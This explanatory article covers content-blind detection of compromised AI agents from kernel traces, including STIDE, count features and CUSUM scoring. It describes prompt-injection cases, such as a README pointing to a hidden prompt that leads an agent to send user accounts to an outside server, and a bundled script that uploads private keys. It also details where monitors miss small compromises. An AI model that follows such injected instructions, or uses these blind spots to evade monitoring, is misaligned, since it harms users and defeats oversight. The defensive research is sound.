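# Detecting a compromised AI agent from moving-window statistics of its system calls, file accesses and network connections

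## What the operating system sees when an agent works

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, so that text from the model can start commands, change files and open network connections. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this on a user's machine, normally with the user's permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes and the network, so the agent's software has to go through it for each of these actions. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call, and ordinary administration tools can log these calls in order as a trace.

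Security researchers have searched such traces for intruders since the 1990s. They describe how a program normally behaves (the baseline) and raise an alarm when it departs from that. This approach is attractive for agents because a monitor might notice a takeover without reading the user's request, the model's output or the contents of any file. One method computes statistics, such as the number of file openings, over a window of consecutive events that moves along the trace, and scores each window by how far its statistics are from the baseline. Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact method on agents. The nearest experiments score a whole session (one run of an agent on one task) or fixed sequences of six calls, so their results apply only partly.

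### One task, from request to kernel

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that passes text between the two. A small task shows how these parts produce system calls. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) gave the Codex agent a bibliography of real and invented references and asked it to write the titles of the invented ones to a file.

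The model's first reply contained a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool (here the shell) and the command to run. Part of that command was `cat /root/test.bib`, which prints the bibliography. The shell starts a new process for it, and `execve` loads the `cat` program into that process. `cat` then opens the bibliography with `openat` and reads it with `read`. The framework returns the printed text to the model, which produces the next tool call.

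A few steps later the agent ran a short piece of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. This is one action in the agent's own log, but the system-level record contains 35 connections to Crossref. For each connection, a program calls `connect` and then sends its data with `sendto`, though many programs use `write` instead.

| System call | What the program asks for | What the record holds |
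|---|---|---|
| `execve` | Start a program | Path of the program, its arguments, success or error |
| `openat` | Open a file | Path, reading or writing, a number for the open file or an error |
| `read` | Fetch bytes from an open file or connection | That number, the size requested, the bytes received |
| `connect` | Open a network connection | Address and port, success or error |
| `sendto` | Send bytes | Size offered, bytes accepted |

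Each record can also include the time of the call and the ID of the process that made it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes four lines from an attack session. In them, a process opens a credentials file, requests up to 8,192 bytes and receives 412, connects to an outside address, and sends 512 bytes. According to the timestamps, all of this happens within about five milliseconds.

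The person who configures the capture decides what the trace contains. King and colleagues recorded 15 kinds of call, including every `read` and `write`, and got about 3,500 events per session. Bühler and colleagues left out most calls on files that were already open, because the earlier `openat` had named the file. Both choices are sensible, but events per minute can't be compared between the two set-ups, so a baseline has to come from the same capture settings as the windows compared with it.

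### How the record is made

The simplest tool is strace. According to Debian's *strace(1)*, it intercepts the system calls of a process and prints each call's name, arguments and return value. It stops the process at each call it traces, which slows down programs that make many such calls.

With eBPF, an administrator loads small programs into the running kernel and attaches them to specific points, such as the entry to `openat`. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The program then sends its event records to an ordinary process through a buffer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attaches its programs to the return from a file operation, because the operation's success and the number of bytes it moved are known only then.

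The audit subsystem, an older logging service in Linux, writes several linked records for each call. One describes the call and its process, and others give the program's arguments, the file path or the network address. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the subsystem's overhead to switching between the kernel and ordinary programs and to copying data between them. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) used five sources together, including audit logs, eBPF and two file-notification services, to reconstruct which process had changed which file.

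Overhead does not look like the main obstacle. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three developer tasks with eBPF, and Cui and colleagues report 0.2 to 3.5% on their workloads. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 8%, but most of that came from an extra mechanism that labels files and connections; capture alone added at most 3.1%. The benchmarks are small, with three to five runs per task in the two studies of coding agents. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for the model, which hides a good deal of the overhead.

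### Tying events to one agent

A computer runs hundreds of processes, so a detector has to separate the agent's events from the rest before it computes any statistics. Including a backup job's events in the agent's trace raises the agent's file count, and omitting those of a script the agent started lowers it. Either error looks like a change in the agent's behaviour.

Monitors usually identify an agent's events by its process tree, which consists of the agent's first process and all of that process's descendants. This is error-prone because some child processes live for only milliseconds and the operating system reuses process numbers. A monitor that keeps a list of the agent's process numbers can attribute an unrelated process's events to the agent if it fails to clear old entries.

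King and colleagues avoid most of this by running each session in its own container, a walled-off environment with its own process numbering. Each container has one strace attached to its first process and writing to its own log. No process outside the container can descend from the traced one, and no two sessions share a log, so every line in a log has to come from the session that log belongs to.

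They also tested this by experiment. In ten trials they ran three sessions at once, 30 in all, and recorded 8,240 events. The workloads were synthetic scripts that put a tag unique to each session into their arguments, file paths and output. Of the recorded lines, 720 carried a tag, and none appeared in the wrong session's log. A separate monitor on the host compared process numbers with the kernel's own list of container members and also found no mismatch. Because the scripts are simpler than agents and the tags cover under a tenth of the lines, the experiment is weaker support than the argument from the design.

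The guarantee ends with the design. King and colleagues name three common deployments outside it:

- agents that run as plain processes on a shared machine, with no wrapper to mark where the agent begins
- long-running background services (daemons) that started before the capture did
- agents inside code editors or desktop applications, where the agent is one part of a program that the user launched

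Many people use coding agents in the last of these ways. Bao and colleagues point out that following the process tree also misses work that an agent schedules to run hours later, after it has exited, because the system's scheduler starts that work from a different branch of the tree. The container design does not protect the sensor either. An agent could try to interfere with its tracer, and King and colleagues assume that any such attempt fails.

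### Anomaly, drift and compromise

Anomalies, behavioural drift and compromise are easy to confuse in a trace. An anomaly is a stretch of behaviour that departs from the baseline. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in the statistics, whatever its cause. An agent is compromised when an attacker's instructions or code steer what it does. A detector can measure anomalies and drift directly from the statistics, but it can only infer compromise, which depends on who controls the agent.

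The bibliography run was a harmless anomaly. Bühler and colleagues ran the task three times with the same agent and model. In the run described above, Crossref gave no clear match for the suspicious titles, so the agent searched the web and ran the download program `curl` 32 times. The other two runs never used `curl`. Those two scored 0.67 for similarity to each other and 0.36 for similarity to the run that did, where 1 means the same commands in the same proportions. All three runs passed all nine of the task's tests. No attacker was involved, and the change was not drift, because the next run might look ordinary again.

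A model upgrade can be expected to cause drift even when the agent has not been compromised. If the new model tests its code more often than the old one did, every later session will have somewhat more `execve` calls, though each session may still fall within the old range and so not count as an anomaly. Published measurements of an actual upgrade are hard to find, but studies that swapped models give some idea of how large the drift could be. When Bühler and colleagues changed only the model inside Codex, the median running time per task ranged from 103 to 413 seconds, enough to distort any per-minute statistic. King and colleagues changed both the model and the framework. Every session under Claude Code had used at least one path in the temporary directory `/tmp`, but 57% of sessions under the replacement used none, because the new framework kept tool results in memory.

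The most important way to compromise an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks the page as data rather than instructions. Zheng and colleagues staged an attack on an agent that had to build a C project. The project's README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as if this were a step of the build. Chen and colleagues stress that the attacker in such cases needs no access to the machine. The agent carries out the attack under its own account and with its own permissions. Attackers can also tamper with a tool that the agent runs, in which case the model's output may contain nothing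 suspicious.

A compromise can add only a few system calls. If a hidden instruction makes the agent open one file that the task did not call for and repeat a line of it in its answer, the trace gains one `openat` and a few `read` calls. The median harmless session that King and colleagues collected has 633 `openat` calls, so one more adds less than 0.2%, well below the difference between two uncompromised runs of the same task. The compromise therefore produces no drift and no usable anomaly in the counts.

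### Counts, names and content

How much a detector can infer depends on which parts of each record it uses. The least informative evidence is the types of events and their counts, sizes and times. File paths, network addresses and program names are more informative. The most informative evidence is the content of the data and what the user wanted.

Bühler and colleagues built a malicious variant of their bibliography task that shows all three clearly. A script bundled with the agent's instructions uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then does the expected work. Counts alone show an added file opening, a connection and some sent bytes in a run that already has plenty of each. Names show a private key file and a host that the task does not need. Content and purpose show that secrets are leaving the machine while the agent checks references.

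Detection "without semantic understanding", or content-blind detection, uses only the lowest grade. The raw log may well hold more, but a content-blind detector ignores it. For example, the strace setting that King and colleagues used keeps up to 256 bytes of each text argument, which is enough to show the start of a credentials file.

Many detectors called "syscall-based" also use the identity of the files, hosts or processes involved. The security rules of Bühler and colleagues apply to single system calls, but they check whether a path lies in a directory of keys and whether a host is on a list of allowed ones. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes another large family, which builds graphs from kernel logs with particular processes, files and network flows as the nodes. The two statistical models of Chen and colleagues use only changes in size and gaps in time, but they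 keep a separate baseline for each file, so they need the path as well. Good results from any of these detectors are therefore little evidence of how well counts alone would work.

The numerical features of King and colleagues come close to being content-blind in the strict sense. They include how many different outside addresses a session contacted, without recording which, and an attacker gains nothing by renaming a file. Computing them still requires reading an address to tell that it is an outside one, and a path to tell that it begins with `/tmp`, but this uses names so little that it seems fair to call the features content-blind. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also applies the label to detectors that count calls to each of the agent's tools. In those detectors, a session that uses only unfamiliar tools becomes a row of zeros. Detectors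 that count system calls largely avoid this problem because the kernel's list of calls changes slowly.

Chen and colleagues express the underlying limit in terms of π(x), the part of an operation x that reaches the detector. If an attacker's operation a and a legitimate operation b satisfy π(a) = π(b), the detector must treat them alike, whatever statistics it uses. Their example is an agent that regularly updates its own memory file. A poisoned update can have the same process, file, operation and even size as a legitimate one. Such matches are more common when π leaves out names and content. Looking at a whole window instead of one operation makes them rarer, provided that the attack changes something else in the window.

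### Measures of accuracy

A detector gives each session or window a score and flags everything above a threshold. Suppose a test contains 100 attack sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions flagged, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. A lower threshold raises both rates. King and colleagues score whole sessions. When a session contains hundreds of windows, a 5% false-positive rate per window produces far more false alarms than 5% per session.

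Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 3 and four harmless runs score 7, 4, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the measure covers all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anyone who watches thousands of sessions a day has to work at false-positive rates this low.

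## Short sequences of system calls as a profile of normal behaviour

A program makes its system calls from fixed places in its code. Whenever a mail server opens a queue file, for example, it runs the same lines and makes the same few calls in the same order, whatever message it is handling. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed using these short sequences as the program's profile. They found that the order of calls was very stable over stretches of five to eleven calls, although complete traces rarely repeat because loops and branches depend on the input.

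An attack is likely to make the program issue system calls in an order it has not produced before, because an intruder who exploits a flaw may push the program into error-handling code that it seldom runs, or may replace part of the running code. The detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described yet. Forrest and colleagues took this idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own proteins ("self") from foreign ones without a list of every germ.

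### How STIDE works

The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, for example that `mmap` can come two places after `open`. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with unbroken sequences. In 1999 Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, described the method under the name STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding). It has four steps:

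1. Record normal runs of the program and keep only the name of each system call.
2. Slide a window of k calls along each trace, one call at a time, and store every distinct sequence. The stored set is the baseline.
3. Slide the same window along a new trace. A sequence that is missing from the baseline is a mismatch.
4. At each point, count the mismatches among the last 20 sequences, and raise an alarm when the count reaches a threshold.

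A program that copies data twice has the normal trace open, read, write, close, open, read, write, close. With k = 3, these eight calls give six windows. Two are repeats, so the baseline has four sequences: open–read–write, read–write–close, write–close–open and close–open–read.

In a later run the program also opens a network connection. The new trace is open, read, write, connect, close, open, read, write, close, which gives seven windows:

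| Window | Sequence | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, write | yes |
| 2 | read, write, connect | no |
| 3 | write, connect, close | no |
| 4 | connect, close, open | no |
| 5 | close, open, read | yes |
| 6 | open, read, write | yes |
| 7 | read, write, close | yes |

Three of the seven windows are mismatches, and they are adjacent because each contains the same `connect`. In general, one call that the baseline lacks causes k mismatches in a row. Warrender and colleagues used k = 6 and, in one comparison, a threshold of 6, so a single unfamiliar call in the middle of a trace would be just enough to raise an alarm.

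The fourth step exists because baselines are incomplete. An isolated mismatch may be a normal sequence that the training runs missed, whereas the intrusions these researchers studied produced mismatches in bursts. The number of mismatches in the last 20 sequences is already a moving-window statistic, but a very restricted one, because 20 familiar sequences score zero whatever calls they contain.

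Suppose the program repeats its normal trace exactly, except that the first `open` names a private login key instead of a settings file. All six windows are in the baseline, so the score is zero. STIDE ignores every argument, so the score would also be zero if `write` handled ten megabytes instead of ten bytes. It would still be zero if the program went through the whole trace a hundred times and copied two hundred files. Hofmeyr and colleagues deliberately left out arguments and timing to see how far the simplest assumption would go, and they accepted that some intrusions might show up only in the omitted data.

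### What it detected on Unix programs

The first experiments used sendmail, a mail program that ran with full administrator rights and had several known security holes. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 test messages that differed in features such as length, content and forwarding. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls in handling them, but the resulting baseline contained only about 1,500 call pairs. Hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

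They then ran three working attacks on sendmail and one on the printing program lpr. With a window of six calls, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs in the attack traces were unfamiliar. These differences are small, and their size did not separate attacks from accidents, since two accounts that forwarded mail to each other in an endless loop gave 1.8%, while the weakest attack gave 0.3%. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because the baseline included every normal variation the researchers had thought of.

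Hofmeyr and colleagues repeated the tests in 1998 with exact sequences of ten calls and added the file-transfer server ftpd:

| Program | How the attack works | Unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|
| sendmail | An oversized log message overwrites part of the running program (syslogd) | 248–529 (17–30%) |
| sendmail | A command-line option appends mail to a protected file (sunsendmailcp) | 92 (25%) |
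| sendmail | Mail to a special address unpacks itself into a file that the sender names (decode) | 7–22 (1–2%) |
| lpr | About 1,000 print jobs trick the program into overwriting a file (lprcp) | 242 (9%) |
| ftpd | A configuration error lets users run programs with administrator rights | 496 (38%) |

The decode attack produced the weakest signal in both experiments. It used an intended feature of older sendmail installations, which passed mail sent to the "decode" address to an unpacking program. Of the five attacks, this one is the most like indirect prompt injection, because it misuses a permitted function. The attacks that replaced code or opened a shell were much easier to detect.

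To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues traced 2,766 real print jobs from 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. A baseline built from 700 jobs gave about one false alarm per 100 of the remaining jobs, or two a day, and doubling the training data halved the rate. Some of these alarms had causes worth an administrator's attention, such as a full disk or a missing system file. The figures are optimistic because the researchers had only one attack on the print program, lpr, and set the threshold just strict enough to catch it.

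They also traced the same program at the University of New Mexico and got a quite different baseline. Compared at a shorter sequence length, the two sites' baselines shared 141 sequences, 40% of one and 29% of the other. A baseline therefore has to come from the site where it will be used, even when the program and operating system are identical. Both baselines still flagged nearly the same sequences in the attack.

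### Better models helped less than simpler programs

Warrender and colleagues asked whether a more sophisticated model would do better. They collected traces of eight programs, mostly recorded during everyday use, including 44.5 million calls from sendmail on a working mail server. The attacks ranged from buffer overflows, which overwrite a program's memory, to tampered copies of the login program.

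They compared STIDE with three alternatives. The simplest, t-stide, also treats a sequence as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data. RIPPER learns rules that predict the last call in a sequence from the earlier ones. A hidden Markov model describes the program as a set of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state.

At thresholds chosen for high detection, STIDE, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each found 96.9% of the attacks on average, and RIPPER found 95.3%. The hidden Markov model was slightly more accurate overall, but training it on the largest dataset took about two months, compared with a few hours for the others. One advantage of the model is that it will probably accept a call made twice in a row if the program has previously made that call one, three or four times in a row. STIDE reports mismatches in this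 case, and in these data they were always false alarms.

The choice of program mattered more than the choice of model. The false-positive rate for one method differed by orders of magnitude between programs, and was worst for sendmail and the New Mexico printing data. Sendmail is a large program whose use varies a lot, and the New Mexico data cover fifteen months, during which users and network settings probably changed. Warrender and colleagues concluded that researchers had spent too much effort on models and too little on choosing what to record.

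Their detection rates need careful reading because any alarm during an attack counted as a success. For the printing attack, one alarm in any of 1,001 jobs was enough. They counted false alarms per sequence, and pointed out that a rate of one in a thousand would mean roughly one false alarm per trace. Agent sessions are longer. At 3,500 events per session, as in the recordings of King and colleagues, even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about one false alarm every three sessions.

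### Why the length of the window matters

Hofmeyr and colleagues needed sequences of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, and six became the customary setting, though no one knew why. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) repeated the experiment and traced the number to one recording of the decode attack. STIDE found no mismatches in that recording with windows of two to five calls, but did with windows of six or more.

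Their explanation is that a new sequence can consist entirely of familiar pieces. Suppose a program normally produces open, read, close when it reads a file and connect, read, sendto when it answers a request over the network. Under attack it produces open, read, sendto, so it may be sending a file out. With k = 2, the windows are open–read and read–sendto, which are both in the baseline. The new combination fits into one window and becomes a mismatch only with k = 3.

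Tan and Maxion call such a combination a minimal foreign sequence, meaning that it never occurs in the normal traces but every shorter part of it does. If the shortest one in an attack has m calls, STIDE can detect the attack only when k is at least m. Changing the alarm threshold can't help when k is smaller, because there are no mismatches to count.

They confirmed this with artificial data. The training trace had a million events of eight kinds, and 98% of it repeated one fixed cycle. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine events into a test trace and tried windows of two to fifteen events. STIDE always detected an inserted sequence when the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never when it was shorter. A detector that estimated the probability of each event from the preceding ones also succeeded with shorter windows, because the familiar pieces that made up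 each inserted sequence were rare in the training data.

Despite that success, false alarms went up when Warrender and colleagues counted rare sequences as mismatches in t-stide, because a few heavily repeated sequences made many other normal ones look rare. A longer window also makes the baseline take longer to fill, because there are far more possible sequences of ten calls than of six. STIDE's average results were no better with ten calls than with six.

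The right length therefore depends on the attack, which the defender does not know in advance. Tan and Maxion mention another group that found that sequences of two calls worked as well as sequences of six on its data. Six is a reasonable default for old sendmail traces, but there is no reason to expect it to suit an agent.

### From sequences to counts

A simpler representation leaves out the order of the calls. *Learning classifiers for misuse and anomaly detection* (Kang, Fuller and Honavar, 2005) represents a trace as a "bag of system calls", a list of how often each call occurs. The normal trace in the example above becomes open 2, read 2, write 2, close 2.

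The two representations react to different changes in that trace:

| Change to the normal trace | Mismatches for STIDE, k = 3 | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Add one `connect` after the first `write` | 3 of 7 windows | `connect` rises from 0 to 1 |
| Swap the first `read` and `write` | 3 of 6 windows | None |
| Repeat the whole trace 100 times | None | Every count is 100 times higher |
| Open a different file | None | None |

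Counting system calls without recording their order loses information that can matter for security. A program that reads a secret file and then sends data makes the same calls as one that sends data and then reads the file, but only the first could have sent the secret. A detector that uses only counts also can't detect a familiar set of calls in an unfamiliar order, which is all that STIDE looks for.

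Counts do measure the amount of activity. The printing attack needed about 1,000 jobs in quick succession on a system that never handled more than 200 in a day. Hofmeyr and colleagues remarked that an observer could easily notice this, and a count of jobs per hour would have detected it. But counts can also cause false alarms. Print jobs differ mainly in how many `read` and `write` pairs they contain, because some documents are longer. Raw counts therefore make a long document look unusual, whereas STIDE ignores this difference.

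A profile of counts is also much smaller. The artificial sendmail traces contained 53 different calls, which allow about 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of ten but need only 53 counts. Counts also do not depend on how the calls of parallel processes interleave. Warrender and colleagues kept a separate trace for each process. If a monitor merges several processes of an agent into one log, neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and STIDE would store sequences that arose only from the timing of the processes.

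Kang and colleagues report that standard learning methods applied to these counts often did better than methods based on unfamiliar sequences, using the New Mexico traces and another collection from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. This is good evidence that order is less essential than the earlier work suggested, at least for those programs. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because part of their work was on misuse detection, in which a classifier learns from examples of known attacks, while STIDE learns only from normal runs.

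Warrender and colleagues rejected whole-trace frequency profiles for live monitoring because a monitor can't compute the profile until the program has finished, which is too late to stop anything. Counting calls within a moving window avoids this delay and keeps a little of their order, because each count belongs to a particular window.

The ADFA-LD dataset, published by researchers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2013, replaced the Unix traces of the 1990s with recordings from a more recent Linux server and attacks such as password guessing and malicious web scripts. It contains only the identity and order of the calls. LID-DS, from Leipzig University, also records arguments, return values and times, so researchers can test what a detector loses by ignoring them. Newer data do not guarantee realistic results. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual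 computers, cites re-evaluations in which learned detectors were less accurate than published when tested under more realistic conditions.

### Which parts of an agent have a narrow repertoire

All of these results depend on the programs doing a limited job in a limited number of ways, which is why Hofmeyr and colleagues chose system services. They contrasted these services with human users, who do many different things and change their habits, and suspected that such less structured behaviour might need a probabilistic model instead of a fixed set of sequences.

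One can check the assumption by plotting the number of distinct sequences as the training trace grows. For lpr, the curve was nearly flat after 1,000 print jobs. If the curve keeps rising, normal work will keep producing mismatches, but if it flattens only once the baseline contains nearly every possible sequence, attacks will produce few or no mismatches.

The processes in an agent's process tree vary in how predictable their system calls are. The framework process is probably the closest to a system service, since it repeatedly sends text to the model, waits for a reply and starts a tool. Small utilities such as `cat` and `ls` also have short, fixed routines. Compilers and package managers are more like sendmail, with a large but perhaps learnable set of call sequences. The method fails most clearly on scripts that the model writes. The Python interpreter starts up in much the same way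 every time, but its later calls depend on a script that did not exist when the baseline was recorded.

The original method would use a separate baseline for each of these programs. Hofmeyr and colleagues followed the copies that a program made of itself but not the new programs it started, and they planned to switch baselines when a new program started. A monitor for agents would have to switch at every `execve`, dozens of times in a session, and would need a baseline for each tool the model might choose.

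The alternative is one baseline for the whole tree, but experiments from 1998 suggest a problem with this. When Hofmeyr and colleagues compared ordinary programs with the sendmail baseline, 57% to 99% of the sequences were not in it. For real attacks, the figure was 1% to 38%. The gap should be smaller for an agent, because its baseline would cover many programs and programs share some sequences. Still, a harmless tool that the agent has never used before could easily look more suspicious than an attack. This is a reason to expect problems with the six-call sequences that researchers have since tried on agents.

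Separate baselines would reduce those false alarms, but they would help detect only some compromises. If an attacker has tampered with a tool, the tool's sequence of calls may change, as it did in the altered login programs that STIDE mostly detected. Indirect prompt injection usually leaves every program intact. When an injected agent runs `cat` on a private key, `cat` makes the same calls as it does for a bibliography. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who had taken over another user's account for a similar reason, because the programs would still behave normally. An injection may change which programs run, how often they run and how much data they move, but a baseline of familiar sequences contains none of this information.

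## Scoring counts and rates over a moving window

To detect a change in how much an agent does, a monitor has to turn each stretch of the trace into a number. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the window: its length, its unit (events, seconds or tool calls) and how far it moves each time.
2. Compute features of the window, such as the number of `openat` calls.
3. Compare each feature with the baseline, usually in standard deviations.
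4. Combine the deviations into one number, the trajectory score of the window.
5. Accumulate the scores of successive windows, so that a small but lasting change adds up.
6. Raise an alarm when the result passes a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

Simple designs leave out some of these steps, and others accumulate each feature separately before combining them.

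### What to count

The 57 kernel features of King and colleagues are a concrete list of what a monitor can count. They compute each feature once per session and pass the numbers to classifiers trained on examples of attacks, so their results don't show how well a comparison with a baseline would work. The features themselves carry over to windows:

| Features | Number | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
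| All calls, the logarithm of that number, kinds of call used | 3 | How much the agent did, and how varied it was |
| Count of each of 14 calls | 14 | The amount of one activity, such as starting programs |
| Logarithm of each count | 14 | The same, with less weight on extreme values |
| Share of each call in all calls | 14 | The mix of activities, whatever the length of the session |
| Smaller of the `write` and `unlink` counts; smaller of `openat` and `write` | 2 | Two activities together, such as writing files and deleting them |
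| Ratios of `execve` to `clone`, `connect` to `sendto`, `write` to `read` | 3 | How programs start, use connections and move data |
| `unlink`, `execve` and `bind` relative to all calls | 3 | Deleting files, starting programs, opening ports |
| Distinct addresses, and distinct outside addresses | 2 | Contact with many machines |
| Distinct paths, and distinct paths under `/tmp` | 2 | Searching through files, creating temporary ones |

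The 14 calls include `unlink`, which deletes a file; `clone`, which creates a process; and `bind`, which reserves a network port.

Pairs of counts can be useful. For example, the ratio of `connect` to `sendto` calls can help distinguish probing from uploading. A program that probes a hundred servers makes many connections and sends little over each, whereas an upload may need hundreds of `sendto` calls on one connection. However, the ratio also changes when a program sends its data with `write`, so it depends on the software as well as on what the agent is doing.

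The list omits byte counts and times, although the trace contains both. Byte counts show how much data moves. The time between writes is short while a script runs and long while the agent waits for the model. The statistical models of Chen and colleagues rely on such information.

The baseline has to come from windows of the same length, because some features can't be scaled down from session totals. An average session in King and colleagues' recordings contains 35 windows of 100 events. If each window has 12 distinct paths, the session may have anywhere from 12 to 420, depending on how many paths the windows share, so dividing the session total by 35 would not reliably give the number per window. Ratios also become erratic in short windows, which may contain only one `sendto` call or none.

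### Distance from the baseline

The usual measure for a single feature is the z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the value in the window, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the baseline. If distinct paths have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, a window with 20 paths has z = 2.

The simplest way to combine many features is to take the largest absolute z-score. This produces many false alarms. If a feature is normally distributed, it lies more than three standard deviations from its mean in 0.27% of windows. With 57 independent features, at least one would do so in about 14% of ordinary windows.

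Features are not independent, however. A program that opens more files usually reads more too, so the two z-scores partly measure the same thing. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x and μ are lists with one entry per feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together in the baseline. Suppose `openat` and `read` counts have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, D is only 2.1, because they normally rise together. If `openat` is two standard deviations above its mean and `read` is two below, D is 8.9. Separate limits of three standard deviations on each count would flag neither window.

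The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate for a long feature list, since 57 features give it 1,653 different variances and covariances. The 14 shares in King and colleagues' list also add up to one, so Σ has no inverse. An operator would have to drop the redundant features or add a small constant to its diagonal. D also doesn't show the direction of a deviation, so an unusually quiet window can score as high as an unusually busy one.

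### Adding up small deviations

A compromised agent may stay close to normal in every single window and still be different on average. There are two standard ways to accumulate such a difference, both from industrial quality control. The exponentially weighted average is

E<sub>t</sub> = λz<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ)E<sub>t−1</sub>

With λ = 0.2, the current window has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. Averaging reduces the noise. If the windows are independent, the standard deviation of E settles at √(λ / (2 − λ)), which is one third here, so a limit of three standard deviations is 1 instead of 3.

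The other method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives the version for upward shifts:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k)

S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds h. Without drift, z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k pulls S back towards zero. S climbs when drift raises the average of z above k. Catching a fall in activity requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

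Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift to be detected. To see why, suppose z is normal with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 without drift and δ with drift. The log of the ratio of the drift density to the no-drift density for one window is then δ(z − δ/2). Summing z − k with k = δ/2 therefore accumulates evidence for drift, and taking the maximum with zero resets the sum whenever the accumulated evidence favours no drift. For δ = 1, an alarm at h = 5 means that the windows since the last zero are at least 148 times as probable with drift as without it.

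In the following invented trace, the number of distinct paths per 100 events has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. Drift raises the mean to 16 from window 3 onwards. The sum uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Window | Distinct paths | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 18 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
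| 7 | 16 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 19 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 17 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| 11 | 12 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 12 | 18 | 1.50 | 5.25 (alarm) |

The sum passes 5 in the tenth window after the drift begins. No single window comes near the three-standard-deviation limit of 24 paths. The weighted average with λ = 0.2 peaks at 0.93 in window 10, just short of its limit of 1.

### How long detection takes

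Statisticians compare these methods by their average run length, the average number of windows until an alarm. It should be long without drift and short with it. JMP, a statistics program, gives these values for a limit of three standard deviations on single windows and for a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Mean distinct paths | Shift in standard deviations | Single-window limit | Cumulative sum |
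|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no drift) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 16 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

When the mean rises to 16, the cumulative sum detects the change four times as fast as the single-window limit and also produces slightly fewer false alarms. The single-window figures can be checked by hand. The limit of 24 is two standard deviations above the new mean, and a normal variable exceeds that in 2.275% of windows, or one in 44. Without drift, the chance of crossing the limit is 0.135% on each side, or one window in 370, which matches the figure in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. The cumulative sum has no such simple formula, but SigmaXL and JMP both give an average of 465.44 windows before an alarm without drift and 10.38 with it.

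The false-alarm figures of 370 and 465 windows are for charts that detect shifts in both directions. The formula above detects only increases, which halves the number of false alarms. The single-window limit then produces one false alarm every 741 windows, and the cumulative sum produces one about every 931. At 35 windows per session, that is roughly one every 21 sessions and one every 27. The detection delays hardly change, because an upward drift rarely triggers the downward alarm.

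The difference in delay matters because agent sessions are short. If drift begins with the first window, the single-window limit has only a 55% chance of firing within the 35 windows, while the cumulative sum almost always fires in time. The sum can start from h/2 instead of zero, which by SigmaXL's figures reduces the delay to 6.35 windows and the false-alarm interval to 430. This head start helps mainly when the session is compromised from the beginning.

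The single-window limit usually catches large jumps sooner than the sum does, and an operator can run both. If the mean rises by five standard deviations, to 32 paths, the single-window limit almost always fires in the first window, while the sum usually needs a second.

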